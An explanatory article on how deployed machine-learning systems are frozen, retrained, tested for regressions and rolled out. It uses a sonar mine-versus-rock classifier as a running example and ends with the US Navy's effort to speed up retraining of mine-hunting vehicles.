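# Train, freeze, retrain: how machine-learning systems are updated after deployment

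## What it means for a deployed system to learn

In machine learning, a program's rules come from examples. A developer collects the examples, chooses a mathematical form for the program, and runs a training procedure that sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Together, these numbers determine the program's output for any input. After training, the developer tests the program, and users then apply it to inputs that were not among the collected examples.

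People often say that a deployed system keeps learning in the field, a phrase that covers several different processes. In some systems, the copy in use updates its own parameters. In many others, that copy makes no changes to itself, and the system only appears to learn because engineers elsewhere send out a replacement.

### A small example: mines and rocks

A data set from the 1980s illustrates training and use. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description accompanying the data, reports experiments by R. Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski, who trained a small neural network to distinguish sonar echoes off a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from echoes off a roughly cylindrical rock. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)* page lists 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Each echo is a row of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, one for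 the energy in each frequency band, with the label M for mine or R for rock.

The network has 60 inputs, a middle layer of "hidden" units and two outputs, one for cylinder and one for rock. Each hidden unit multiplies the 60 inputs by its own 60 weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. Each output does the same with the hidden units' values. With 12 hidden units, the network has 60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 weights, not counting the constant that each unit usually adds to its sum.

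Training starts from random weights, here between −0.3 and +0.3. The procedure feeds in an echo, compares the outputs with the label, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Under the standard rule, a weight w becomes w − η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the adjustment. Gorman and Sejnowski used a slightly different version of this rule and went through the whole training set 300 times.

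To test whether the result worked on unfamiliar echoes, they randomly divided the 208 echoes into 13 groups of 16, trained on twelve groups and tested on the thirteenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. Networks with 12 hidden units correctly classified 99.8% of the training echoes and 84.7% of the test echoes. Only the test figure indicates how well a network would work in service, since a list of the training echoes with their labels would score 100% on the training set but could not classify new echoes.

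A system can act without a human and still not learn. Suppose a navy installs one of these networks on a survey boat. For each echo, the network takes in 60 numbers and produces two, and its 744 weights stay the same. The navy could wire the "mine" output to a demolition charge and let the boat work for a year with no human in the loop, and the weights would still match the ones that left the laboratory.

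A frozen model is one whose parameters do not change while it is in service. Medical regulators call such a model "locked". The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The second condition matters more than the first, because a frozen model can fail the first. Many chatbots pick each word partly at random, so a frozen chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

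The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction in different terms. "Learned AI" stays under the designer's direct control, while "learning AI" adapts in the operational environment. The roadmap also advises against human-centric language for AI, and "learning" is a fair example of the problem. The boat returns from each patrol with the same 744 numbers and perhaps a disk full of data, but the word suggests that it has become a little wiser, as a recruit might.

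### Online learning and retraining

Online learning means running the update rule in service. Each incoming echo adjusts the weights, and the system uses the adjusted weights to classify the next echo, with no separately tested release in between. "Online" does not refer to the internet here. The FAA avoids the term because of that possible confusion, and lawyers who review weapons call the same thing "in situ learning". Besides a processor on the boat, online learning needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and echoes at sea arrive without an M or R label. Someone has to send down a diver, or the designer has to find a substitute for the label, such as whether a second sonar pass agrees with the first. A bad substitute shifts the weights the wrong way, and nobody reviews the change before it takes effect.

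Retraining happens at the developer's base. The boat records echoes and sends them back, and analysts label them. The developer then trains a new set of weights on old data, new data or both. The boat keeps running on its old weights until the new set has been tested, approved and installed.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 techniques for building or altering a model along six dimensions, including persistence, or how long a change lasts. It separates retraining from continual learning by persistence. Both adjust a model's parameters by the same kind of procedure, using data that arrive in batches over time. Retraining overwrites the earlier parameters with a new fixed checkpoint (a saved set of parameters). In continual learning, each update adds to what the model learned earlier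 and is designed not to damage it. Engineers call such damage catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains only on the newest data can lose accuracy on older cases because it uses the same parameters for both.

When continual learning has a known end, such as a finite list of tasks to add, the developer can declare all the planned changes in advance. Afdideh and colleagues argue that with an open-ended stream of data, the model's behaviour is "never stable", so tests at fixed intervals are no longer adequate and monitoring must be continuous. They also grant that retraining effectively becomes continual learning when its updates are constrained to prevent forgetting.

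For a boat at sea, it matters where the model is updated and whether the update is tested before use, as well as whether new learning adds to the old or replaces it. A developer can train last month's weights on this month's echoes at base, under constraints, and then test and number the result like any other release. On the boat, this would be no different from ordinary retraining. Online learning instead updates the model on the boat and puts the result into use without testing it first. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) uses the term "continual learning" more loosely, applying it to agents that adapt without any gradient-based change to their parameters.

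### Three meanings of "it learns in the field"

The statement that a fleet of survey boats "learns from every mission" could mean three things. The software on each boat may update its own weights. Or the weights may stay fixed while the boat adds to a store of records, such as a chart of every rock that divers have already checked, which the program consults before it gives an answer. Or the boats may only collect data, which the developer uses ashore to train the next release.

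Changes to the store of records are the easiest to mistake for changes in the model. Afdideh and colleagues point out that stored records can have a lasting effect on a system's behaviour across sessions while its parameters stay the same. Agents that keep written notes work this way. In medical devices, by contrast, learning normally took place at the developer's base when the FDA announced its discussion paper in 2019. The agency described the AI products it had authorised so far as locked algorithms that do not learn with each use and that the manufacturer modifies.

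The FDA discussion paper offers outsiders a first step in testing which claim is true: giving the system the same inputs before and after an update and comparing the outputs. A difference shows that something has changed, but not what, because all three processes can produce it. The paper's term "adaptive algorithm" could apply to two of them, since it describes adaptation as a learning stage followed by an update when the new version goes into use, which fits much automated retraining. To tell the processes apart, an outsider would need to inspect the parameters, be able to wipe the records, and preferably have a second boat for comparison.

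| What "it learns" means | Parameter file on the unit | Same input after wiping stored records | Two units with the same release, after different missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit updates its own parameters | Changes with no new release | A changed answer can persist | Can answer differently |
| The unit adds to stored records | Stays identical | The old answer returns | Can differ until somebody wipes the records |
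| The developer retrains and ships a release | Changes only at installation | Wiping makes no difference | Answer alike |

These checks have gaps. Some techniques update parameters during a session and restore them when it closes, so comparing the file before and after would miss the change. An online learner can also keep one central set of parameters for all its users. Two users then see the same shift, and only the developer's release log shows that no new version went out. A customer who reaches a model through a website usually cannot inspect the parameter file at all and must rely largely on what the developer discloses.

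### Why developers freeze models, and what it costs them

Let A(θ, P) be the accuracy of a model with parameters θ on cases from a population P. A test estimates this accuracy for one θ, that of the version tested, and one P, the population that supplied the test cases. The main argument for freezing is that it keeps θ fixed. If the boat's weights change after every echo, then by the end of the first day the network in use is no longer the one that was tested.

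The old score is still informative, since a slightly altered network will probably get most of the same echoes right, but only retesting can show which ones. In a second series of experiments, Gorman and Sejnowski used a test set of 104 echoes, on which their 12-unit networks averaged 90.4%, or about 94 correct. Two networks could each get 94 right and fail on ten entirely different echoes. Replacing one with the other would leave the score unchanged but introduce ten new mistakes, which engineers call regressions. Across ten runs on identical training data in that series, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, presumably because each run began from different random weights.

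The FAA reasons similarly in its AI safety roadmap. In a passage that Urban Air Mobility News quotes, the agency says a developer can assure the safety of learned AI as part of design and validation. Learning AI, however, may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and so weakens its initial safety profile, according to another passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

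Regulators could approve the learning process instead of the version. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* uses the term "update problem" for the choice between authorising only the algorithm that the manufacturer submitted and authorising one that can keep adapting, when much of the expected benefit comes from the capacity to adapt. To approve the process, regulators would need evidence covering every set of weights that the field data might produce, and those data do not exist yet. A designer can reduce what the evidence must cover by limiting how far the weights may move or by testing again at short intervals, but each limit also gives up some of the adaptation.

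The better objection to freezing is that it fixes only one of the two terms, and P also changes. Drift is a change in field conditions over time that makes a frozen model less accurate. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two main forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, as when the boat starts to approach objects from unfamiliar angles. In concept drift, that relation changes. If a manufacturer adopts a mine casing that echoes like stone, the same 60 numbers that used to come from a rock will sometimes come from a mine.

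In the sonar experiments, each network trained on 192 echoes when the data was split at random, and a few splits gave poor results. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* tentatively attributes these to test echoes from angles that were scarce in the training set. When Gorman and Sejnowski balanced the angles across training and test, accuracy for networks of the same size rose from 84.7% to 90.4%, with only 104 echoes to train on. This is limited evidence because they tested only one balanced split, and the simplest networks, with no hidden layer, did worse on it (73.1% against 77.1%). Still, every network with a hidden layer was more accurate when the training and test cases were better matched, despite the smaller training set.

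After deployment, nothing ensures that incoming data will match the training data. An FDA research project on frequently updated algorithms starts from the observation that their performance decays as clinical practice shifts, new diseases such as COVID-19 emerge and the mix of patients changes. A frozen model keeps applying its old parameters until a new release arrives. Covariate shift tends to be detectable, because software can compare incoming data with the training data without knowing any correct answers. Concept drift typically takes fresh labels to repair. Online learning avoids the wait for a release, but those labels cost money whether the developer retrains the model or the deployed system updates itself.

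Developers have handled this trade-off in different ways. Some retrain a system out of service and then release the new version. Examples include military systems, medical devices, robotaxis, a coding assistant that receives a new version every few hours, and a ChatGPT update that passed its tests but that OpenAI then withdrew. Some news, ride-hailing and chat systems instead update while in service, in line with an argument that deployed systems should never stop learning. Some agents keep notes while their parameters stay fixed.

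## One update cycle, step by step

Replacing a frozen model follows a fairly standard sequence. The developer collects data, cleans it, trains a model, tests it on data that has not been cleaned, freezes the model, gives it a version number and deploys it. The developer then monitors the system, collects data from the field, labels it and retrains. The developer tests the new version against the old one, and someone approves the new version. The developer then releases it in stages and keeps the old version available for rollback.

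*Persistent Machine Learning for Government Applications* (Haley, Dettmering and colleagues, 2019) describes such a cycle for military training equipment that has no steady network connection. One example is a speech recogniser for practising the handover of casualties from one medic to another. It starts with general English. During exercises, the device records what trainees say. When it can next connect, it sends the recordings to a central repository, where larger computers retrain the recogniser. The device then receives the new model as it would a software update, much as the survey boats receive retrained weights.

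### Collecting and cleansing

A developer's first data come from places where the developer or the customer has already been. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, gave the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee the example of a system that recognises enemy tanks (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The available pictures might all show tanks against a dark green European background, with no desert, jungle or arctic. He proposed adding artificial images with other backgrounds. Lord Browne objected that the people who create such images bring their own biases, and the general agreed that nobody can eliminate bias completely.

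Analysts then clean the data by deleting duplicates and corrupt records and correcting wrong labels. Duplicates are especially harmful if one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, because the network can then get the test example right by having memorized it.

During training, a wrong label, such as an R on a mine, moves the weights in the wrong direction. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a small two-layer network mathematically and finds two stages. At first, the network fits only the correctly labelled examples. If training continues, it starts to memorise the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new cases falls. Stopping early gives some protection, but the developer needs a few trustworthy labels to know when to stop.

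Correcting labels usually helps. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) compares models trained on cleaned data with the same models trained after 30% or 50% of the labels were swapped, and no model did better with the swapped labels. This is an easy test to pass, because randomly swapping half of a set of yes-or-no labels removes all their information.

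In practice, developers do not know which labels are wrong, and automatic detectors can only flag those that may be. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tried three detectors on 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598. Neither leaving suspected apps out of training nor flipping the labels of those 7,598 improved the model. The paper's explanation is that the suspected apps were the difficult cases, from which the model learns where the boundary between the classes lies. But the test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so the test could have hidden a real improvement.

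*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) favours aggressive filtering. It argues that keeping a mislabelled example often does more harm than discarding a good one, especially in a large data set with plenty of similar examples. That seems right for common cases, but rare cases have few similar examples to replace the ones discarded. If a sonar training set has six echoes from half-buried mines and a filter discards four as suspicious, the network has only two left to learn from, and missing such a mine could sink a ship.

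It helps to separate records that are wrong from inputs that are only messy. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) found that one handwriting collection had many badly segmented or wrongly oriented images, which didn't match their transcriptions. Removing them before training improved recognition. An echo with engine noise in it, by contrast, is only messy. Its label is right, and the boat will pick up many more like it. If analysts delete such echoes, the network will train on quieter data than it will receive in use.

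### Testing on unclean data

When a system is about to enter service, its test data should represent the data it will receive in the field. The developer therefore sets some field data aside before cleansing begins and leaves the inputs as they arrived, with their noise, gaps and oddities. The test labels must still be correct, because the developer measures the system's outputs against them.

In GovCIO Media's *Defense Officials Highlight Problem First Approach to AI Development*, a Marine Corps official named Clark says that prototypes trained on clean, well-organised synthetic laboratory data often work poorly in service, because real data are messy and keep changing. Testing on held-back laboratory data does not expose the problem. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) reports five training runs of a small image classifier, each with about 30 pictures per class. The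 held-out pictures came from the same conditions as the training pictures, and in every run accuracy on them was higher than on the live camera, where small changes in distance, angle or light could cause errors.

Much larger models have the same trouble. *RealSWE* (2026) gave seven coding models a set of programming tasks, first with the original problem statements and then with requests worded more like those of real users. All seven solved fewer tasks with the reworded requests. The spread among four of the leading models also grew from 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, so the tidy original wording had understated differences that might matter to a buyer.

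The real system most like the survey boats counts salmon, using sonar sensors that fisheries put in rivers along the Pacific coast of North America. Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026), in *CFC26*, report that models that did well on a 2022 benchmark did worse in deployment, and that the drop was larger the more a river differed from the one in training. Their new benchmark has 4,363 videos from eleven sites. It tests models on recordings made later than their training data, as happens in deployment, and can also test them on a river excluded from training.

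At the Mad River in California, the counting error was 80% of true crossings for a model trained without data from the river, and 33% for a model whose training data included it. At the Eel River, the error stayed at 80% even with local training data, which Van Horn and colleagues attribute to small fish at long range. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, more field data should help at the Mad River, while the Eel River may need a better sensor.

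*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses the gap between field and test performance as a sum, R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a, with one term for each assumption a that the test makes. For the boat, the assumptions might include a calm sea, a clean transducer and mines of known makes. The sum is approximate because the size of a term depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. The developer can use it to rank the assumptions and check the important ones before deployment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of a test as part of the claim. On that view, "91% accurate" is incomplete unless the claim also specifies the waters, the season and the equipment.

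Errors in test labels are easy to overlook. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 15% of the records were wrong. Cleaning the training data cut a model's true average error by 22%, from 0.175 to 0.136 (in powers of ten). Measured against uncorrected test records, the same two models had average errors of 0.319 and 0.269, so the improvement appeared to be only 16%. When Van Horn and colleagues had part of the older salmon data relabelled, the new labels contained 55.1% more fish tracks. Under the old labels, a model that correctly found one of those extra fish would have been marked wrong.

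Discarding cases with unreliable labels can make the test too easy, however. Van Horn and colleagues dropped 2,794 annotated videos during quality control, and they say the main reason was poor annotation rather than difficult scenes. But they also dropped videos when nobody could resolve a disagreement between reviewers, and reviewers presumably disagree most about murky footage. A developer who drops cases should at least report how many and why, and perhaps keep the disputed ones as a separate set for a person to review.

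### Freezing, numbering, deploying and monitoring

If the model passes, the developer freezes it and gives it a version number, which should cover more than the weights. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* defines software to include program code, operating procedures, all relevant data, and documents such as test plans and user manuals. On the boat, the release would consist of the 744 weights, the code that turns sound into 60 numbers, the threshold at which an output counts as a mine, and a record of the training data and test results. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 has made a new version, even though the weights haven't changed.

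Once the release is in service, the developer watches for signs that conditions no longer match those of the test. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit, lists drift, changes in operational context, misuse, and loss of skill among the people who work with the system. Some of this monitoring needs no labelled data. If the share of echoes that a boat flags as mines rises from 0.2% to 1% in a week, something has changed, but somebody has to look at the data to find out whether the cause is the seabed, the transducer or an actual minefield.

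### What comes back from the field

Boats have limited storage and poor connections, so they cannot send everything. Keeping only the echoes that the detector flagged saves space, but it biases the returned data, and collecting more data the same way will not remove the bias.

In an invented example, a fleet records 100,000 echoes, of which 200 come from mines. The detector flags 160 of the mines and 50 rocks, and misses the other 40 mines. If the boats log only detections, analysts receive 210 echoes. They label them and find the 50 false alarms, which the next version can learn from, but the 40 missed mines are not in the data. On this data the old version appears to have caught every mine, 160 out of 160, when it caught only 80%. A new version can only match that score or do worse, because finding any of the 40 missed mines would not improve its score. After a few rounds, the fleet could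 have very few false alarms but miss as many mines as when it started, or more.

Staff who check the output of salmon counters face a similar imbalance. They can review the model's detections fairly quickly, but they have to search the footage to find fish it missed. Even the new salmon benchmark has a mild form of the bias, because Van Horn and colleagues cut each clip around a crossing that an expert had already marked.

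Random sampling is the most statistically sound remedy. Each boat also saves a random sample of its unflagged echoes for analysts to label. This gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate but finds very few misses. In the invented fleet, 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged echoes would contain an average of 0.4 mines.

Logging uncertain cases is more productive. The boat saves echoes that scored just below the threshold, where missed mines should be more common. It will not save a mine that the network confidently took for a rock, and a confident model can be wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) note in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that a language model can write a fluent program with high confidence that still fails its tests. Saving the most extreme readings works badly because the boat might mostly send home sensor faults. In *No Value Is Better Than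 a Wrong Value*, when 15% of the records were wrong, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values.

A sensible scheme combines the rules. The boat could keep every flagged echo, one in ten uncertain echoes and one in a thousand of the rest, and record which rule saved each. When analysts estimate the miss rate, they count each echo from the last group as a thousand. Divers or a second sonar should also occasionally search a small area completely, regardless of what the detector flagged there.

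The returned data then need labels, and labellers differ. Taniel Yusef of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 29 June (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that if she and a committee member each did the labelling, her 80% accuracy and his "might not be the same thing". Written rules help, as does giving some cases to two people and measuring how often they agree. Labellers should not see the model's answer first, because they may go along with it. Harder problems include labels altered by the model's own effect on events and data that somebody has corrupted on purpose.

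### Retraining

Haley and colleagues list three possible triggers for retraining: the arrival of any relevant new record, a set number of new records, and a fixed interval, if new records have arrived in that time. Afdideh and colleagues add falling performance, detected drift, changes in the systems that supply the data, and a person's decision. A trigger only starts the training run, and the developer does not have to release the resulting model.

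The developer must also choose how much old data to use. Afdideh and colleagues describe a range from the full collection, which limits catastrophic forgetting, to a recent window, which adapts faster. For mines, the full collection seems safer because older types still work. Some of the returned data must go into the test set instead of the training set, and it is better to divide the data by mission than by echo. Ten echoes off the same rock are nearly the same case, so if seven go into training and three into the test, the score will overstate how well the network handles new objects.

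Retraining a model on new data can make it worse on some cases, even when all the old data is kept. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines this problem in text classifiers, including the kind used in chatbots and virtual assistants. The retrained models were more accurate overall but got some cases wrong that the old ones had got right. The paper proposes blending the old weights with the new.

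### Testing the new version against the old

A regression is also called a negative flip, and a case that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two counts. To see the individual flips, the developer runs both versions on the same cases.

In another invented example, the test set has 1,000 unclean echoes with carefully checked labels. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 915.

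| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be luck. It leaves out the 945 cases on which both versions were right or both wrong, since they favour neither version. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the other 55 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break. Without continuity correction, the test statistic is (35 − 20)² / (35 + 20) = 15²/55, or about 4.1. The p-value is about 0.04, meaning that equally accurate versions would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. With the continuity correction, the statistic falls to about 3.6 and the p-value rises to about 0.06, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate at best.

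Pairing the results matters a good deal. If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 echoes, scores of 900 and 915 would give a p-value of about 0.25. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites work on how comparing models on the same test set can give tighter bounds than computing a separate confidence interval for each. Scores of 900 and 915 could also have come from 95 fixes and 80 breaks, for which the statistic is only 1.3.

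The labels on the 55 cases are worth rechecking before anyone argues about them, because some of the "breaks" may be cases where the new version is right and the label is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, rechecking these labels is enough to settle the comparison, since a wrong label on any other case changes both versions' scores equally.

The p-value does not show whether the 20 regressions are acceptable. Suppose 31 of the 35 fixes are rocks that the old version had called mines, and the other four are mines it had missed. Of the 20 regressions, eight are rocks and twelve are mines. The new version then raises fewer false alarms but misses eight more mines than the old one. McNemar's test on the mines alone gives (12 − 4)²/16 = 4.0, which is roughly as strong a sign of harm as the overall figure is of improvement. The developer should name the groups that matter before the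 test, because splitting the results enough ways will turn up a significant loss somewhere.

Van Horn and colleagues found a real case of this at the Chemainus River, where the training method with the lowest total counting error, 0.39, had the worst error in direction. Its mistakes cancelled out the entire net movement of fish in the direction most of them were swimming. Fishery managers report this net movement.

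Regressions are common in language models too. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of successive models. In their main comparisons, the newer version was better on average by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 of the problems the researchers counted, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. In one general-knowledge example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

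Reports use two definitions of the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all test cases, which gives 2.0% in the sonar example. Sheng and Lu divide them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 2.2%. The gap between the two rates is wider when the old version was less accurate. Neither rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which *MUSCLE* (2024) argues should count. A user who has learned to work around an old mistake may not spot a new one.

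*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests that a developer can compile a set of critical use cases and run every new version on it, in addition to the general test set. Suppose the boat's developer has 300 such cases, and the new version gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so a perfect score still allows a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, no failures in n cases allows a rate of up to about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 cases without a failure. By the same rule, if analysts find no mines in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged echoes from the invented fleet, there could still be about 300 in the rest.

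The rule assumes that the 300 cases are a random sample of the critical situations the boat will meet. But engineers usually pick them by hand, often because an earlier version failed on them. A perfect score then shows that those faults have not come back, and the 1% limit does not strictly apply.

### Why a test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased result when nobody has used it to choose the model. After the first release, that condition no longer quite holds. The developer sees that version 1 fails on echoes at steep angles, collects more of them, and changes the network until the score goes up. No test echo has entered the training set, but the engineers have learned about the test echoes, and some of the higher score may reflect quirks of these 1,000 cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point, saying that a developer who properly evaluates one model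 and turns to a second the next day does not have a test set for the second.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that if k models are fixed in advance and the test set has n cases, the possible error in the scores grows only as √(log k / n). If each model depends on earlier results, the guarantee is exponentially worse in k, and once k reaches n it guarantees nothing. The safe but laborious solution is to use a new test set for each release. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases as T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²), for T releases, a margin ε and a permitted chance of error δ. Ten releases, with a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, would require labelling about 7,500 new cases per release, or 75,000 in all.

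Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than theory allows. Researchers have published hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition benchmark, and have surely run thousands more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* recounts that when other researchers collected new test images by the same procedure, scores generally dropped, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. This may be partly because successful models resemble each other. ImageNet's large number of classes also seems to help, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A sonar network that only distinguishes mines from rocks would get little of this benefit because it has just two classes.

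A test set stays useful longer when developers see less of the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to check many successive models on one set without overfitting to it, by limiting what the analyst learns from each check. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends tests that are hidden from developers or regularly refreshed. Refreshing makes sense for a fielded system anyway because conditions change. The developer could use one set for daily work, keep another with a separate team for release decisions, and replace part of that second set with recent field data each time. The critical cases can stay the same for years, as long as nobody treats the results on them as an estimate of field accuracy.

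### Signing off

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) quotes a description of testing as the activity that produces the evidence to complete an assurance argument. Sign-off is the decision that the argument is good enough. At some companies automatic tests make that decision, but where a named person does, an accuracy score is not much to go on. For the boat, the person signing would need to see:

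- the version number and everything that has changed since the last release, including code, thresholds and training data;
- where and when the test echoes were recorded, which conditions are missing, and how many cases the analysts dropped;
- results for both versions on the same echoes, with mines and rocks shown separately;
- all 20 regressions, one by one, with the label checked again and a note from someone who knows what each mistake would mean at sea;
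- the result on the critical cases, with the number of cases and the failure rate that this number still allows;
- how often the developer has already used the test set;
- the plan for rollout, including the measurements that would stop it and the name of the person who can give the order.

The signer should also weigh the risk of refusing the update, since the old version would stay in service with its own errors, including 35 on this test set that the new one would have avoided. In the invented case, with eight more missed mines, refusal is still probably the right choice. The developer might instead lower the threshold so that the network flags more echoes, and give up some of the reduction in false alarms. This would be a new version and would have to go through the test again.

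It helps if the person who approves the update is not also responsible for delivering it on time, because that responsibility would make it easier to believe that the regressions are rare cases.

### Rolling out in stages, and rolling back

A cautious developer starts by running the new version in shadow. Both versions process every echo on the boat, but the crew sees only the old version's answers, and the developer compares the two sets of answers afterwards. This tests both versions on the same fresh, uncleaned data at little risk. It does not show how the crew would react to the new version's mistakes.

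Next, the new version replaces the old one on two boats, then on ten, then on the whole fleet, with a pause for review at each stage. Early stages are good at catching gross faults, such as crashes or a flood of false alarms, but poor at catching a small rise in missed mines. If two boats pass ten known practice mines and detect them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The length of each pause should depend on how many relevant cases the boats have met, because a fixed number of days may not provide enough.

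Updating a fleet in stages matters because every copy of a frozen model has the same faults. Copinger-Symes told the Lords committee that after a serious incident the armed forces would stop using all similar systems until they had found the cause. If half the boats still run the old version, the navy does not have to take the whole fleet out of service.

To be able to roll back an update, the developer keeps the complete old release, including the code and settings that go with its weights, and practises reinstalling it. The old weights are useless if the code now produces 64 numbers per echo instead of 60. After a rollback, somebody still has to resurvey the areas where the new version may have missed mines. The data that version sent home also need to carry its version number, so that analysts know which detector selected them.

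A developer can also keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models, routing the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to be regressions back to the earlier version. Of three examples they describe, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because each request sent to the old model also gives up a possible improvement. Risky requests were also hard to identify. On a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted regressions well only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly, and nobody has that information once the system is in use. Across all questions, confidence was not much better than chance.

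## Military systems: retraining after fielding and the legal review of weapons

The US Navy searches for mines with unmanned underwater vehicles. Software on board picks out possible mines in sonar and camera images, a task known as automatic target recognition. Developers retrain the models away from the vehicles and then load the new version, and the Navy has made this cycle much faster since 2022. Faster retraining creates a legal difficulty for weapons that select their own targets. Many governments must review a new weapon before their forces use it, and a retrained model may behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed.

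### Retraining the Navy's mine hunters

A side-scan sonar sends sound out to both sides of a vehicle and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes, strip by strip. Sailors used to examine these images themselves to tell explosives from fish traps. By 2024, models on the vehicles did most of this work, and sailors reviewed the images the vehicles sent them, according to a Bloomberg report republished by gCaptain. Captain Cameron Chen's briefing slides give the MK 18 family of vehicles as the programme's main example. In an older system, Knifefish, the learned algorithms processed the sensor data after the crew had recovered the vehicle, according to *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

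Beck and Plumb report in *DIU and CDAO* (2025) that when the Navy moved a set of vehicles from one area to another, their recognition software raised false alarms. Douglas Beck was then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and Radha Plumb was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Officials told Bloomberg that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii, and that a model has to tell objects apart against sand, rock or debris. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals from small firms, describes a similar problem in cluttered coastal waters, where recognition gets worse and the software confuses marine life with targets.

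Much of this is covariate shift. A fish trap in the Red Sea still has the same label, but its surroundings look different. New kinds of mine are a separate problem, because the training data may contain nothing like them. In both cases developers need labelled images from the new conditions before they can retrain the model.

In industry, Beck and Plumb write, developers would do all this quickly. In the Department of Defense, whose data was stored on separate secure networks, people had to fly hard drives from place to place, and an update took six months. In 2022, the Navy and DIU began a joint project to shorten update times, called Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations (AMMO). DIU evaluated 30 commercial proposals, and five companies received prototype agreements: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Their contracts had a combined ceiling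 of $7.5 million.

The companies supplied the parts of a pipeline. Chen's slides list tools for tracking training experiments, checking a model's performance, recording its lineage (which data and earlier models it came from), shrinking it to fit on the vehicle and monitoring its predictions in use. Domino's software connected these parts, so that several contractors could work on the same models without exposing their data to one another. The Navy can also now send a new model to a vehicle that has surfaced. Previously, crews had to take the vehicle out of the water to update it.

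Almost all of these changes concern moving data, keeping records and delivering files. The project did not need a new way for a network to learn, and none of these accounts describes a vehicle that adjusts its own weights at sea.

### What the 97% figure measures

The best-known result comes from a naval exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update the models fell by 97%, from six months to a few days.

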